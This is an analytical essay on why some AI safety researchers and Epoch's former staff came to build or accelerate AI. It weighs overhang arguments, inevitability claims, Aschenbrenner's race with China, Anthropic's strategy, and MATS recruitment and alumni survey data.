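Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote one of the most detailed replies to *What just happened?*. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made things worse, he should change his own plans. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that they made things worse. Many of the faults customers notice most in AI products are alignment faults, so nearly any progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell.

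Marks also thought things could be much worse, since today's models mostly refrain from harm they could do and write out much of their reasoning in words people can read. He partly credited the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo answered that most of the good news was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. But that uncertainty also makes it harder to show that safety researchers achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Another commenter argued that "pessimization" should mean doing worse than if the field had never existed, and thought that, at today's level of AI, alignment is probably in better shape than it would have been without the field. It is easier to argue that safety researchers would have done more good by staying out of capabilities work than that they made things worse overall.

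Kulveit agreed with Ngo about the pressures but doubted that most people could resist them for long. His group got almost no credit for the ideas it kept to itself, and until 2026 it had trouble keeping people and raising money. In his experience, people's beliefs shift until well-paid work looks harmless or even helpful, and they seldom decide to do harm for a high salary. Intelligence is little protection, because clever people invent better justifications. The students in the bargaining experiment showed the same kind of bias.

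Plain disagreement may also explain some of this behavior. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the future alignment work has less reason to object to making them more capable now. They could have helped build GPT-3 without deceiving themselves, but would look much like a colleague who had talked themselves into it.

### The argument for going faster now

Some researchers thought that faster progress now would make AI safer later. They were worried about an overhang, which is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could allow a sudden jump in AI ability later. The argument goes like this:

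1. AI's abilities depend on chips, money and ideas. Money and ideas can arrive quickly, but chip factories take years to build.
2. If developers hold back on money and ideas, the world's stock of chips keeps growing anyway.
3. Eventually someone shows what those chips can do. Money and researchers pour in, and AI improves very fast until it reaches the limit set by the supply of chips.
4. Safety researchers learn most from AI that is almost dangerous, so they should want that stage to last as long as possible, even if it starts sooner.

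Suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation raises AI by one level, and that developers are now at level 3. The world's chips would allow level 4 today, level 5 in three years and level 6 in six. AI starts to show dangerous behavior at level 5 and could take over at level 6. If developers spend heavily now, they soon reach the chip limit and can then advance only as it rises, so safety researchers have three years between level 5 and level 6. If developers instead stay at level 3 for six years and then advance three levels in one year, they reach level 6 after seven years, with four months between level 5 and level 6. Early spending brings level 6 forward by one year but gives safety researchers two years and eight months more at level 5, the most useful stage for their work.

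Now suppose chips aren't the limit, and each level takes two years of research whenever the work begins. Developers who start today reach level 5 in year 4 and level 6 in year 6. If they start three years later, they reach those levels in years 7 and 9. The useful stage lasts two years either way, so starting early only brings everything forward by three years.

Early spending can also raise the chip limit. If it leads investors to build so many factories that the limit in the first example rises twice as fast, AI reaches level 6 in year 3, and the useful stage lasts 18 months. That is still better than four months, but the world has four fewer years to prepare than it would have had by waiting.

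Christiano used this argument in defending RLHF. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He also preferred that the first AI to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because at the lower price developers would have more room to increase their spending quickly afterward.

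Ngo objects that people chose whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would slow progress later. Christiano and others argued for investment, better algorithms and greater public awareness of what AI can do. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up everything, nothing is left to slow progress. Chips were the best candidate for a limit, but huge sums are now going into making more of them. Ngo says Aschenbrenner's investment firm recently put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

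Ngo also remembers OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The argument and the plan are hard to reconcile, though Altman may have changed his mind rather than lied.

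A defender of the overhang argument replied that the argument is about how fast AI improves at each level of ability, whatever the date. The defender reasoned that even if AI starts improving itself through software alone, it will improve more slowly if this happens sooner, because the world will have fewer chips. But the defender admitted that impressive products can attract more money for chips, which weakens the argument. Another reader thought the timing had turned out about as badly as it could, because self-improvement now seems likely to begin just as investment in chips is growing fastest. Marks found most of Christiano's defense of RLHF solid but thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

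The argument works best when speeding up one part of AI development doesn't speed up the part that limits the rest. A minor improvement in algorithms might meet that condition, but ChatGPT almost certainly didn't, because its success drew billions of dollars into the industry, and chips are among the main things the industry buys.

### People who saw the same progress and objected

Working close to fast AI progress does not always make people favor speed. Jacob Coxon turned against it in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported his complaint that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon cited the progress he and his colleagues had witnessed as a reason for alarm.

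After Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, two current employees publicly agreed with him. Nolan (2026) describes this as unusual in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, because earlier warnings from people leaving AI companies hadn't drawn the same public support from important staff who stayed. Only weeks before, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push AI's capabilities forward. He suspected that employees had gradually grown used to the change, though Coxon, at least, had not.

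The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown that same month, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Few people are closer to the work, but a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. These calls therefore don't rule out that closeness to the work has affected what the companies do.

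Other people left more quietly. Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021 to do theoretical research at a small organization that Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, later joined. Irving went to the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work at AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought it was often worth doing anyway, but found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day." Working at OpenAI hadn't reassured Kokotajlo either.

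Ngo thinks these departures fit his account fairly well, because after a few years a job at a famous laboratory adds less to a person's wealth and reputation. That may be true, but if prestige explains both why people stay and why they leave, his account is very hard to test. A better test would be to ask new employees what they believe about AI risk, then ask them again two years later, even if they have left. Nobody seems to have published such a survey.

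Public resignations are also a poor guide to how many people object. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* explained that Coxon had first found an interested journalist, then timed his announcement to match the story. Other people who quit probably won't get the same attention. Refusals are even less visible. A researcher on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team told Ngo's readers that he had argued against WebGPT's safety rationale at the time and had worked instead on how models go wrong when they pursue a flawed measure of success. Before he said this, few outsiders would have had reason to count him as an objector.

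These cases suggest that working close to AI does more to convince people that it will be powerful than to make them like the idea. Irving urged DeepMind to build its own large language model after seeing what such models could do, while Coxon resigned after seeing far more capable systems. How people act on that conviction depends on what they already feared and wanted, and on whether they think someone else would build powerful AI anyway.

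### Epoch was further away

This explanation fits Mechanize's founders less well than it fits the laboratory researchers. At Epoch, the founders studied AI progress from outside the companies developing the technology, and they judged that progress to be slower than many insiders did. If excitement about rapid progress had drawn them in, they would probably have expected more progress sooner.

They also faced different social pressure, because their employer depended on safety funders. Nobody has shown that they held back criticism of AI companies to please colleagues. Measurement is the part of the explanation that fits them best. Epoch's work on benchmarks made the company easier to start, but it doesn't explain why they wanted AI sooner.

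If working close to fast-moving AI changes people's minds, Besiroglu's forecasts should move toward those of his new colleagues at Google DeepMind. But forecasters outside the companies have also shortened their timelines, so a shorter timeline from him would be weak evidence that the job changed his mind.

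## Did they conclude that AGI would arrive anyway?

According to the inevitability argument, AGI will arrive whatever any one person, firm or country does, so even someone with doubts about it may decide to work on it. Mechanize's founders argue that society can't avoid full automation and should be glad to have it soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the founders of Anthropic also expect AGI to arrive regardless, but they think it matters a great deal who builds it, so they want the right country or company to get there first.

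### A stream flowing into a valley

In October 2025, nearly six months after the launch, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compared humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument goes like this:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses.
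2. Once the earlier technologies exist, someone soon takes the next step, and it hardly matters who.
3. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions, because often only one solution is efficient.
4. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide, attempts to do without it fail.
5. AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that only assists them.
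6. Full automation will therefore come, and the only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

The founders list several inventions that two people made independently, to show how quickly inventions follow once they are possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

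Their main example of societies converging is the Aztecs and the Spanish, who met when Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. To illustrate the advantage of replacing workers, the founders say that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

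The double inventions are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. They are weaker evidence of how soon an invention arrives after it becomes possible, because two people who invent something in the same year may both be late. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI startup Workshop Labs, gives examples of very late inventions in *Technocalvinism*. He writes that the ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

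The founders could fairly reply that these societies had few close rivals who would take advantage if they went without a useful invention, while AI companies have many. Competition is therefore the most important part of their argument, and the best way to test it is to check whether competing societies have ever held back a valuable technology.

### Technologies that people held back

The founders consider two apparent counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power plants, but they say it could do without them because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison, since nothing else is as powerful and several countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning remains unused almost everywhere, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage,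 and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

They also cite failed attempts to restrict technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, readers who discussed the essay with Kulveit pointed out that the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than at the height of the Cold War and that countries have refrained from using them. One reader recalled that China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, though the secret offered enormous profits to anyone who could learn it. Another thought that cloning exceptional mathematicians might be an immense advantage, and that delaying superintelligent AI by even one generation could be very useful. Software is harder to guard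 than silkworms, but these cases show that even if a technology can only be delayed, the delay can last longer than a human life.

Drago says the founders' position is unfalsifiable because, if people hold a technology back, the founders can always conclude that its advantages weren't decisive. This is a fair complaint about how they handle cloning, but they do give some criteria in advance: the benefits must be quick, very large and unavailable by other means. AI that can do most jobs would probably meet all three.

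Drago's best example is renewable energy. For a long time solar and wind power couldn't compete with coal, but governments subsidized them and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. The founders accept that people can choose among energy sources because substitutes exist. But people created these substitutes on purpose, because they disliked coal's effects, so whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on earlier choices.

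The evidence makes it plausible that humanity won't give up advanced AI permanently. It gives much weaker support to the founders' broader claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever anyone chooses.

### From "it will come" to "we should speed it up"

Even if the founders are right that full automation is certain, whether anyone should speed it up depends on whether people can change when it arrives and how well it turns out for them.

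| | People can't change how it turns out | People can change how it turns out |
|---|---|---|
| **People can't change when it arrives** | Helping and refusing to help are equally pointless. | Speeding up is pointless. People should work on safety, laws and who controls AI. |
| **People can change when it arrives** | Sooner is better if the result will be good, and worse if it will be bad. | Speed is worthwhile only if the earlier benefits outweigh any harm from having less time to prepare. |

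Inevitability alone doesn't justify speed in any box of the table. If a rival would have sold the same RL environments to the same customers in the same month, Mechanize does no harm by selling them, but it doesn't bring cures any closer either. A founder therefore can't cite the rival to excuse the harm and still take credit for the benefit.

The founders accept that timing can change, because they write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable." Their job advertisement at the end invites engineers to help accelerate it. It is consistent to work to bring forward something you think is certain, if you think it is good and your work affects the date. A researcher may be sure that someone will eventually cure a disease and still want the cure this year. Drago, however, finds the founders' position inconsistent and compares it to that of Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history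 and then wrote a pamphlet to start one.

It is hard to say how much difference one company makes. Other startups were selling similar environments, which suggests that Mechanize was replaceable. But the size of the deal Google negotiated suggests that Google couldn't easily get the same technology and people elsewhere. Drago similarly argues that if so few AI researchers can push the field forward that companies offer some of them fortunes, the decisions of those few matter.

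So the founders have to defend speed on its merits. Their essay closes with a short passage on longer lives, new inventions and the end of chronic pain. Two weeks later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made a fuller case in *Life after work*. They expect wages to collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but think most people will live well on investments, rents and government payments. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. They calculate that the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year if the US economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it.

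That outcome depends on what governments do with the money. Drago notes that many other oil-rich countries have treated their people badly, since rulers who don't need their citizens' work have little reason to invest in them. He also quotes an article from earlier in 2025, before the inevitability essay, in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years. Barnett also warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AGI might well make them worse off. So at least one of the founders thought that full automation could turn out well or badly, which puts their case in the bottom right-hand box of the table.

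### What can still vary

Even if AI eventually takes over most work, people may be able to choose what developers build first. Drago wants them to start with systems that make individual workers more productive, specialized scientific tools, and AI models that ordinary people own and control. He thinks these products could improve quickly because they would have many customers, but that developers have to build them soon, because people who have lost their jobs can't buy much. Workshop Labs is developing this kind of AI, so Drago has a commercial interest in the argument too.

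He admits that tools for workers may not stay competitive at every task forever. The founders' thousand robots are a strong reason to expect they won't. But a long period in which people still earn wages and have political influence could lead to different laws and ownership by the time the robots arrive.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who largely agrees that technology shapes society, compares how Britain's colonies became independent. Britain was too small to keep its empire forever. Canada and Australia separated from it gradually, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. A commenter on Kulveit's post put it more simply, saying that a car going 60 miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall.

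The founders' best reply is one they had made to Patel in April 2025, that nobody can tell which actions today will improve the details, though they didn't claim the details were fixed. Erdil agreed that people now have more influence, perhaps by orders of magnitude, over the distant future than people did 2,000 years ago, but he thought it was still quite low. Besiroglu expected many companies and organizations to bring about the transition, so that economic pressures would shape it more than any one laboratory's preferences. He estimated that a year's delay would cost people something like tens of trillions of dollars in consumption. On this view, a company can know that an earlier transition is better even though it can't know whether it is making the transition safer or more dangerous.

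This is a much better argument for speed than inevitability, but it counts a very small benefit and leaves out risks that may be just as small. Suppose Mechanize brings full automation forward by one day, and AI medicine then prevents nearly all deaths. About 160,000 people die each day, or roughly one in 50,000 of those alive. If the company's work also raises the chance that AI kills everyone by more than one in 50,000, it can be expected to kill more people than it saves, even without counting future generations. Nobody can estimate one startup's effect that precisely, so the founders can fairly say they don't know the added risk, but critics can reply that the benefit is unknown too.

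### Aschenbrenner's race with China

People who expect AGI to arrive regardless can still think it matters who builds it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world, which are to build a safer machine that takes over first or to try to stop anyone from building such machines. It criticizes people worried about extinction because they have tended to dismiss slowing AI down.

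In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race China to superintelligence. He wrote that once AI can do AI research, millions of copies could make a decade's worth of progress in a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons a few decades more advanced quickly defeated Iraq's large army. He thought China could catch up by building power plants and data centers faster, and by stealing American research from badly guarded laboratories.

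He argued for a lead partly on safety grounds, because a country two years ahead of its rival, unlike one only two months ahead, has time to stop and fix a dangerous system. He therefore wanted tight security at the laboratories, data centers on American soil and, eventually, a government-led project. Once the United States was clearly ahead, it could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for agreeing not to race.

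The main objection is that a race may destroy the lead that is supposed to make the race safe. If American leaders announce that superintelligence will decide who rules the world, China has a strong reason to spend more, steal more and perhaps sabotage data centers before the United States finishes. That reason gets stronger as the weapon becomes more decisive. The United States would also have to give up part of its lead just when the lead seemed most valuable.

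Erdil doubted one of Aschenbrenner's premises. When Patel asked whether a lead of six months or a year could win a war, Erdil said that even the China of 1990 might have had good enough nuclear missiles to deter an attack today. Aschenbrenner had argued that superintelligence could defeat such deterrents, for instance by finding submarines that are now almost undetectable. If Erdil is right, it matters less which country comes first, so the case for racing is weaker.

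The dates are consistent with Aschenbrenner having believed this, at least in part, before he had a financial stake in it. He warned OpenAI's board about poor security before he started his investment firm. But he didn't publish his full case for expansion until about the time he was launching the firm, so it is harder to separate from his financial interests.

### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

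Anthropic has described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders than to leave the field to others. Its founders also argue that the most serious dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. Those models are expensive to train, so the company has to sell products to pay for them.

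They also hope to influence their rivals, a strategy Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy requiring stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This is some evidence that a leading company can set an example, though copying a policy is easier than following it when doing so becomes expensive.

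Critics object that a company can't join a race without making it faster. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most common tests, and its competitors had to respond. The argument for joining the race also has no natural stopping point. It justified matching competitors' models and then surpassing them, because a company that falls behind loses money and influence. Whether joining has done more good than harm depends on how much Anthropic has sped up other companies and how much more careful it has made them, and nobody has measured either effect.

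Amodei considers less of AI's development inevitable than Mechanize's founders do. In April 2025, he wrote that nobody can stop AI's progress, but that people can still change the order in which developers build things, the uses they choose and how AI reaches society. Mechanize's founders denied that people have much control over that order.

The belief that AGI was inevitable explains Anthropic's origins better than Mechanize's. Amodei was already arguing for scaling up quickly at OpenAI, before he had his own company to defend. But AGI looked less inevitable then, and he and his colleagues helped change that through GPT-3, whose success encouraged rivals to build their own large models. By the time they founded Anthropic in 2021, they could truthfully say that others would continue without them.

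### What Mechanize's founders said earlier

If the founders started Mechanize because they believed AGI was inevitable, that belief should appear in what they said before the launch. Barnett's earlier writing contains evidence both for and against this. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, he argued that any country that broke a ban could become enormously rich, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would make a ban increasingly hard to enforce. He thought that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

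But he also thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. That November he wrote, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, that substantial regulation would probably come by default, and he urged effective altruists to focus on making it thoughtful. He was arguing against a pause partly because he thought the world might adopt one. These views don't strictly contradict the 2025 essay, which allows for delay, but they are very different from the claim that "little can stop" automation.

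Erdil and Besiroglu were also less certain in 2023. When they reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, they listed how strongly governments would respond as one of the main open questions.

By April 2025 they had a theory of history much like the one in the essay. Patel said that British abolitionists had helped end slavery by persuading people that it was wrong. Erdil answered that industrialization had made slavery inefficient, and that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. He expected some countries to welcome AI and grow faster than those that restricted it, and agreed that one such country might be enough to start explosive growth. But when Patel asked whether he should give up on preventing digital minds from suffering, Erdil said no, and recommended training current systems to care about suffering and preparing institutions to act later.

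Besiroglu thought people were in an even worse position to improve the distant future than someone in the 1500s was to improve today's world, a claim about how little anyone can foresee. Six months later, the founders described the future as already written. They can believe both if they mean that the technology is predictable and its effects on people aren't, but that would mean the effects aren't fixed.

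Patel also asked them directly why speeding up automation was good. They cited wealth, better products and lives saved, and didn't say that someone else would do it anyway. As far as the public record shows, they made inevitability their main argument only after the company had spent months hiring and facing criticism.

Kulveit sees the essay as another case of clever people justifying harmful work, and suspects that the founders have too much at stake to see that they have a choice. One commenter saw further evidence in how the founders spent most of the essay on inevitability and little on whether automation is good. *Life after work* weakens that point, since it is almost entirely about the benefits of automation. Barnett was also optimistic about AI before Mechanize, but he was much less certain then that nobody could stop it.

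The essay may simply have been a recruiting pitch. Drago calls the claim of inevitability the most effective recruiting tactic of people who argue this way, and it would help a company hire engineers who feel uneasy about automating other people's jobs. Engineers who already think automation is wonderful don't need to be told it is unavoidable. The founders may believe the essay, but it works better as a response to recruits' doubts than as an explanation of the founders' own decision.

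Barnett's reply to Kulveit is the clearest evidence of his motives. He cited medical progress and prosperity, his usual reasons for faster AI, and said that even if a pause made a violent AI takeover less likely, the benefits of going faster would justify the remaining risk. He would therefore want to continue even if every developer could agree to stop.

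## Did the field recruit people already inclined this way?

Suppose a safety training program admits 100 people, and 5 of them already want AI to arrive sooner. All 100 read about AI risk, learn how developers train models and meet people at AI companies. A few years later the same 5 say publicly that AI should arrive sooner, and nobody else does. The program hasn't changed anyone's mind, even though critics can truthfully say that its alumni include 5 acceleration advocates.

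This is a selection effect, which comes from who enters a group, whereas a training effect comes from the training or the work changing people. If only one of the five had favored speed on arrival and the program had persuaded the other four, critics would still count five advocates. As with employees of AI companies, the only way to tell these cases apart is to ask the same people before and after. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if three of the original five lost their enthusiasm and three classmates gained it, the total would stay the same even though the program had changed six people's minds.

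When people leave the field, it becomes harder to tell how studying AI risk affects people's views. Suppose 100 people study AI risk, 10 of them become convinced that the danger is small, and 8 of those 10 quit for other work. Anyone who surveys the 92 who remain will find only 2 of these skeptics, and may conclude that studying AI risk almost never reassures people.

### What draws people in

Most people who enter the field think AI will transform the world. Many also have technical talent, a taste for contrarian argument or an interest in forecasting for its own sake. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe." Joining it therefore often meant ignoring the experts, which probably attracted contrarians.

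Someone who expects AI to transform the world also sees a huge market for it. Technical talent helps a founder build the product, and a contrarian may be more willing to bet on an idea that others doubt. These traits should therefore make people more likely to found AI companies as well as to join the safety field. An interest in forecasting is probably a weaker predictor, since anyone can show it by entering predictions on a website. A person can have all of these traits without being afraid of AI. These links are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured the traits in people entering the field.

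Concern about AI usually came from friends and reading. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its grantmaking staff, reports that 25 percent put a university group among their top four influences, 20 percent named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 11 percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. The funder found some respondents through the organizations it was asking about, so the figures probably exaggerate those organizations' influence.

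The Mechanize founders came partly by another route, through the forecasting site Metaculus. Welcome to the Jungle's *Mechanize* lists Besiroglu as a former research scientist at MIT and head of strategy and operations at Metaculus. Barnett had been a data scientist there. He had also written scripts for Rational Animations, which makes videos about AI risk and related ideas, so he knew the usual arguments well. One EA Forum reader who listened to several hours of Epoch's podcasts thought its researchers placed themselves between two camps. To this listener, they seemed to believe that academics had good models but didn't take AI seriously, while safety researchers took AI seriously but had poor models. The listener thought Erdil and Barnett were almost openly mocking the traditional arguments for AI risk by the last hour of their discussion.

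### Who gets in

MATS, one of the field's main training fellowships, pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Around 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and about 120 received offers.

MATS tested whether applicants' opinions predicted their success. It asked them to rank the risks from AI and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference answer. Mentors later listed the candidates they wanted. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors listed 15.1 percent of the applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth.

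MATS tends to choose people whose views resemble its own, but not very strictly. By these figures, about 1 in 11 of the candidates mentors listed came from the fifth of applicants who agreed least with the reference answer. The agreement score may also partly reflect how much applicants had read, or how well they guessed what MATS wanted to hear. Two people can also rank the risks identically while disagreeing about how fast to build AI.

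MATS is open to more than one school of thought. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the host asked Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, whether someone who expected AGI in 2063 would be alone there. Kidd said there was plenty of room for such people and compared MATS to an index fund, which spreads its money over many bets.

MATS also wants some founders. It calls one type of researcher a "Connector," someone who defines new research agendas and often starts an organization. MATS says about 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Its examples include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Workshop Labs, Drago's company. Many of the qualities needed to start Apollo would also help someone start Mechanize.

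### Did the founders belong to the safety community?

Besiroglu maintains that Mechanize's founders never belonged to the safety community. If that is true, there is no conversion to explain. Tao Lin remembered them as never having opposed acceleration, but regarded them as former allies "in one context."

In the exchange that thezvi collected, Ngo stood by most of his criticism because the founders had benefited from engaging with the community. Oliver Habryka objected more directly to Lin's account, saying the founders had clearly communicated safety priorities online. He quoted a statement from three months earlier that AI risks were worth investigating and preparing for.

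Jaime Sevilla made that statement, and he didn't join Mechanize. He had called slowing AI down a mistake the same month, so he evidently saw no contradiction between taking the risks seriously and wanting AI to advance quickly. His statement is some evidence of how Epoch presented itself, but a poor guide to what Barnett, Besiroglu or Erdil believed.

Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that he still considers himself an effective altruist, because he believes in using evidence to improve the world and in choosing problems by their scale. He complained that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in the movement, even though the case for it depended on many uncertain assumptions. One of Mechanize's investors said Barnett had been in the movement for a decade.

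Another forum reader didn't think Barnett had betrayed EA's principles, since he could explain his company in terms of them, or the cause of AI safety, since he had never accepted its main arguments. The reader was less sure whether he had betrayed the people in the field, many of whom had probably thought of Epoch's staff as colleagues.

They had some reason to think so. In *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, Epoch used the EA Forum to seek $6.07 million over two years, and it was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. But a commenter who reviewed those posts found no specific mention of the safety community. Epoch's stated aim in 2022 was better governance, which didn't have to mean slower AI. On a donation website, *Epoch AI* described Epoch's audience as "policymakers, industry leaders, and society." Two months after Mechanize's launch, Epoch AI (2025) gave its mission as improving society's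 understanding of where AI is heading. Someone who wanted faster AI could have honestly accepted a job at Epoch on any of these terms.

Epoch's donors also wanted different things. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $600,000 in January 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long given money to reduce AI risk. The same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race to superintelligence, gave $200,000 toward a pilot for a new benchmark. Coefficient Giving already knew about Mechanize by October 2026, when, according to Epoch AI, it made another grant of $22.7 million. The departures evidently hadn't destroyed its confidence in Epoch's work.

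Much of this dispute is about what it means to belong to the safety community. If it means wanting AI to slow down, no acceleration advocate can belong, and there is nothing to explain. If it means working for an organization that safety donors fund, posting on the field's forums and debating its members, the founders belonged. Lin was mainly describing what the founders believed, and Ngo what they had gained, so both could be right.

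### How many trainees go into capabilities work?

Three founders are hard to interpret without knowing how many people had similar training and did something else. MATS has published several counts of what its alumni do next:

| Group | People counted | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni of the first four programs, surveyed in 2024 | 72 (46% response rate) | 78% in alignment research, 1.4% in capabilities work |
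| Fellows who stayed for a 2024 extension, about five months later | 36 | 61% full-time in AI safety, 22% in some safety-related work |
| Alumni surveyed in 2025 | 106 | By cohort, 83–100% at AI safety organizations and 50–100% at leading AI companies |

The 1.4 percent in the first row represents one person. MATS heard from two more alumni in capabilities work after it had closed the data, and listed them without adding them to the statistics. MATS reports that two of these three people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that the third worked with safety startups at a business incubator. Many people wouldn't call the third person's job capabilities work. The sample is so small that a few people can multiply the rate by five. MATS originally published a figure of 7 percent because it mistakenly included two people who hadn't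 finished one of the four programs in time.

The alumni who didn't answer matter more. The response rate was 46 percent, so about 85 alumni did not respond, and people building more powerful models may be reluctant to fill in a safety program's questionnaire. If one in six nonrespondents had gone into capabilities work, the true share of alumni in that work would have been nearly 10 percent.

Respondents also chose their own labels. MATS says that alumni on safety teams at the big AI companies generally described their work as alignment, though some also ticked capabilities. A researcher who trains a chatbot to follow instructions could honestly choose either. The survey therefore can't show how many alumni worked at AI companies. The 2025 survey can't either, because its categories must overlap or contain errors. It counted 94 percent of respondents in the newest cohort as working at AI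 safety organizations and 100 percent as working at leading AI companies. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

Tracking careers may give a better figure than a voluntary survey. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a commenter who appears to work for MATS said its long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. MATS says 80 percent of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Together, these figures would put about 10 percent in capabilities work, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. The groups and definitions may differ, but one would expect such a gap if people in capabilities work were less likely to answer the survey.

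Even 10 percent may be a good result for safety. Another commenter imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people to each side, capabilities would gain 5 percent more researchers and safety 50 percent more, leaving 7 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher instead of 10. But the calculation assumes that everyone on the same side contributes about equally, and that safety researchers don't also make AI more capable.

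The first assumption is false for founders. A third commenter argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to interest people in existential risk. The commenter said that anyone who counts those companies should probably conclude that recruiting people has done more harm than good so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly should count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of people who took the danger seriously and tried to do something about it. He still thought it plausible that the harm was greater. No alumni survey can settle this, because surveys weight everyone equally and one person in a class of 500 may matter more than the other 499.

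MATS's figures are also a poor guide to Epoch. Three researchers left Epoch to start a capabilities company. Their listed careers were at Metaculus, MIT and Epoch, so a count of MATS alumni would miss them. Epoch was small, so the three were a large share of its researchers, but they founded the company together, which makes them closer to one case than to three.

A person's job isn't a reliable sign of their opinions. Someone on Anthropic's pretraining team may wish every company would slow down, and a safety nonprofit may employ someone who is glad that no company will.

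### What safety researchers think about slowing down

In spring 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. But most also disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable, although they expected their colleagues to agree.

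AE Studio recruited almost all of its survey respondents through LessWrong and gave $40 to a safety organization for each eligible response. One participant later admitted that they had answered mainly for the donation and weren't sure they qualified as an alignment researcher. The same person found in the published data that about 55 percent of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause. If that figure is right, support for a pause may be weaker among established researchers than in the whole sample.

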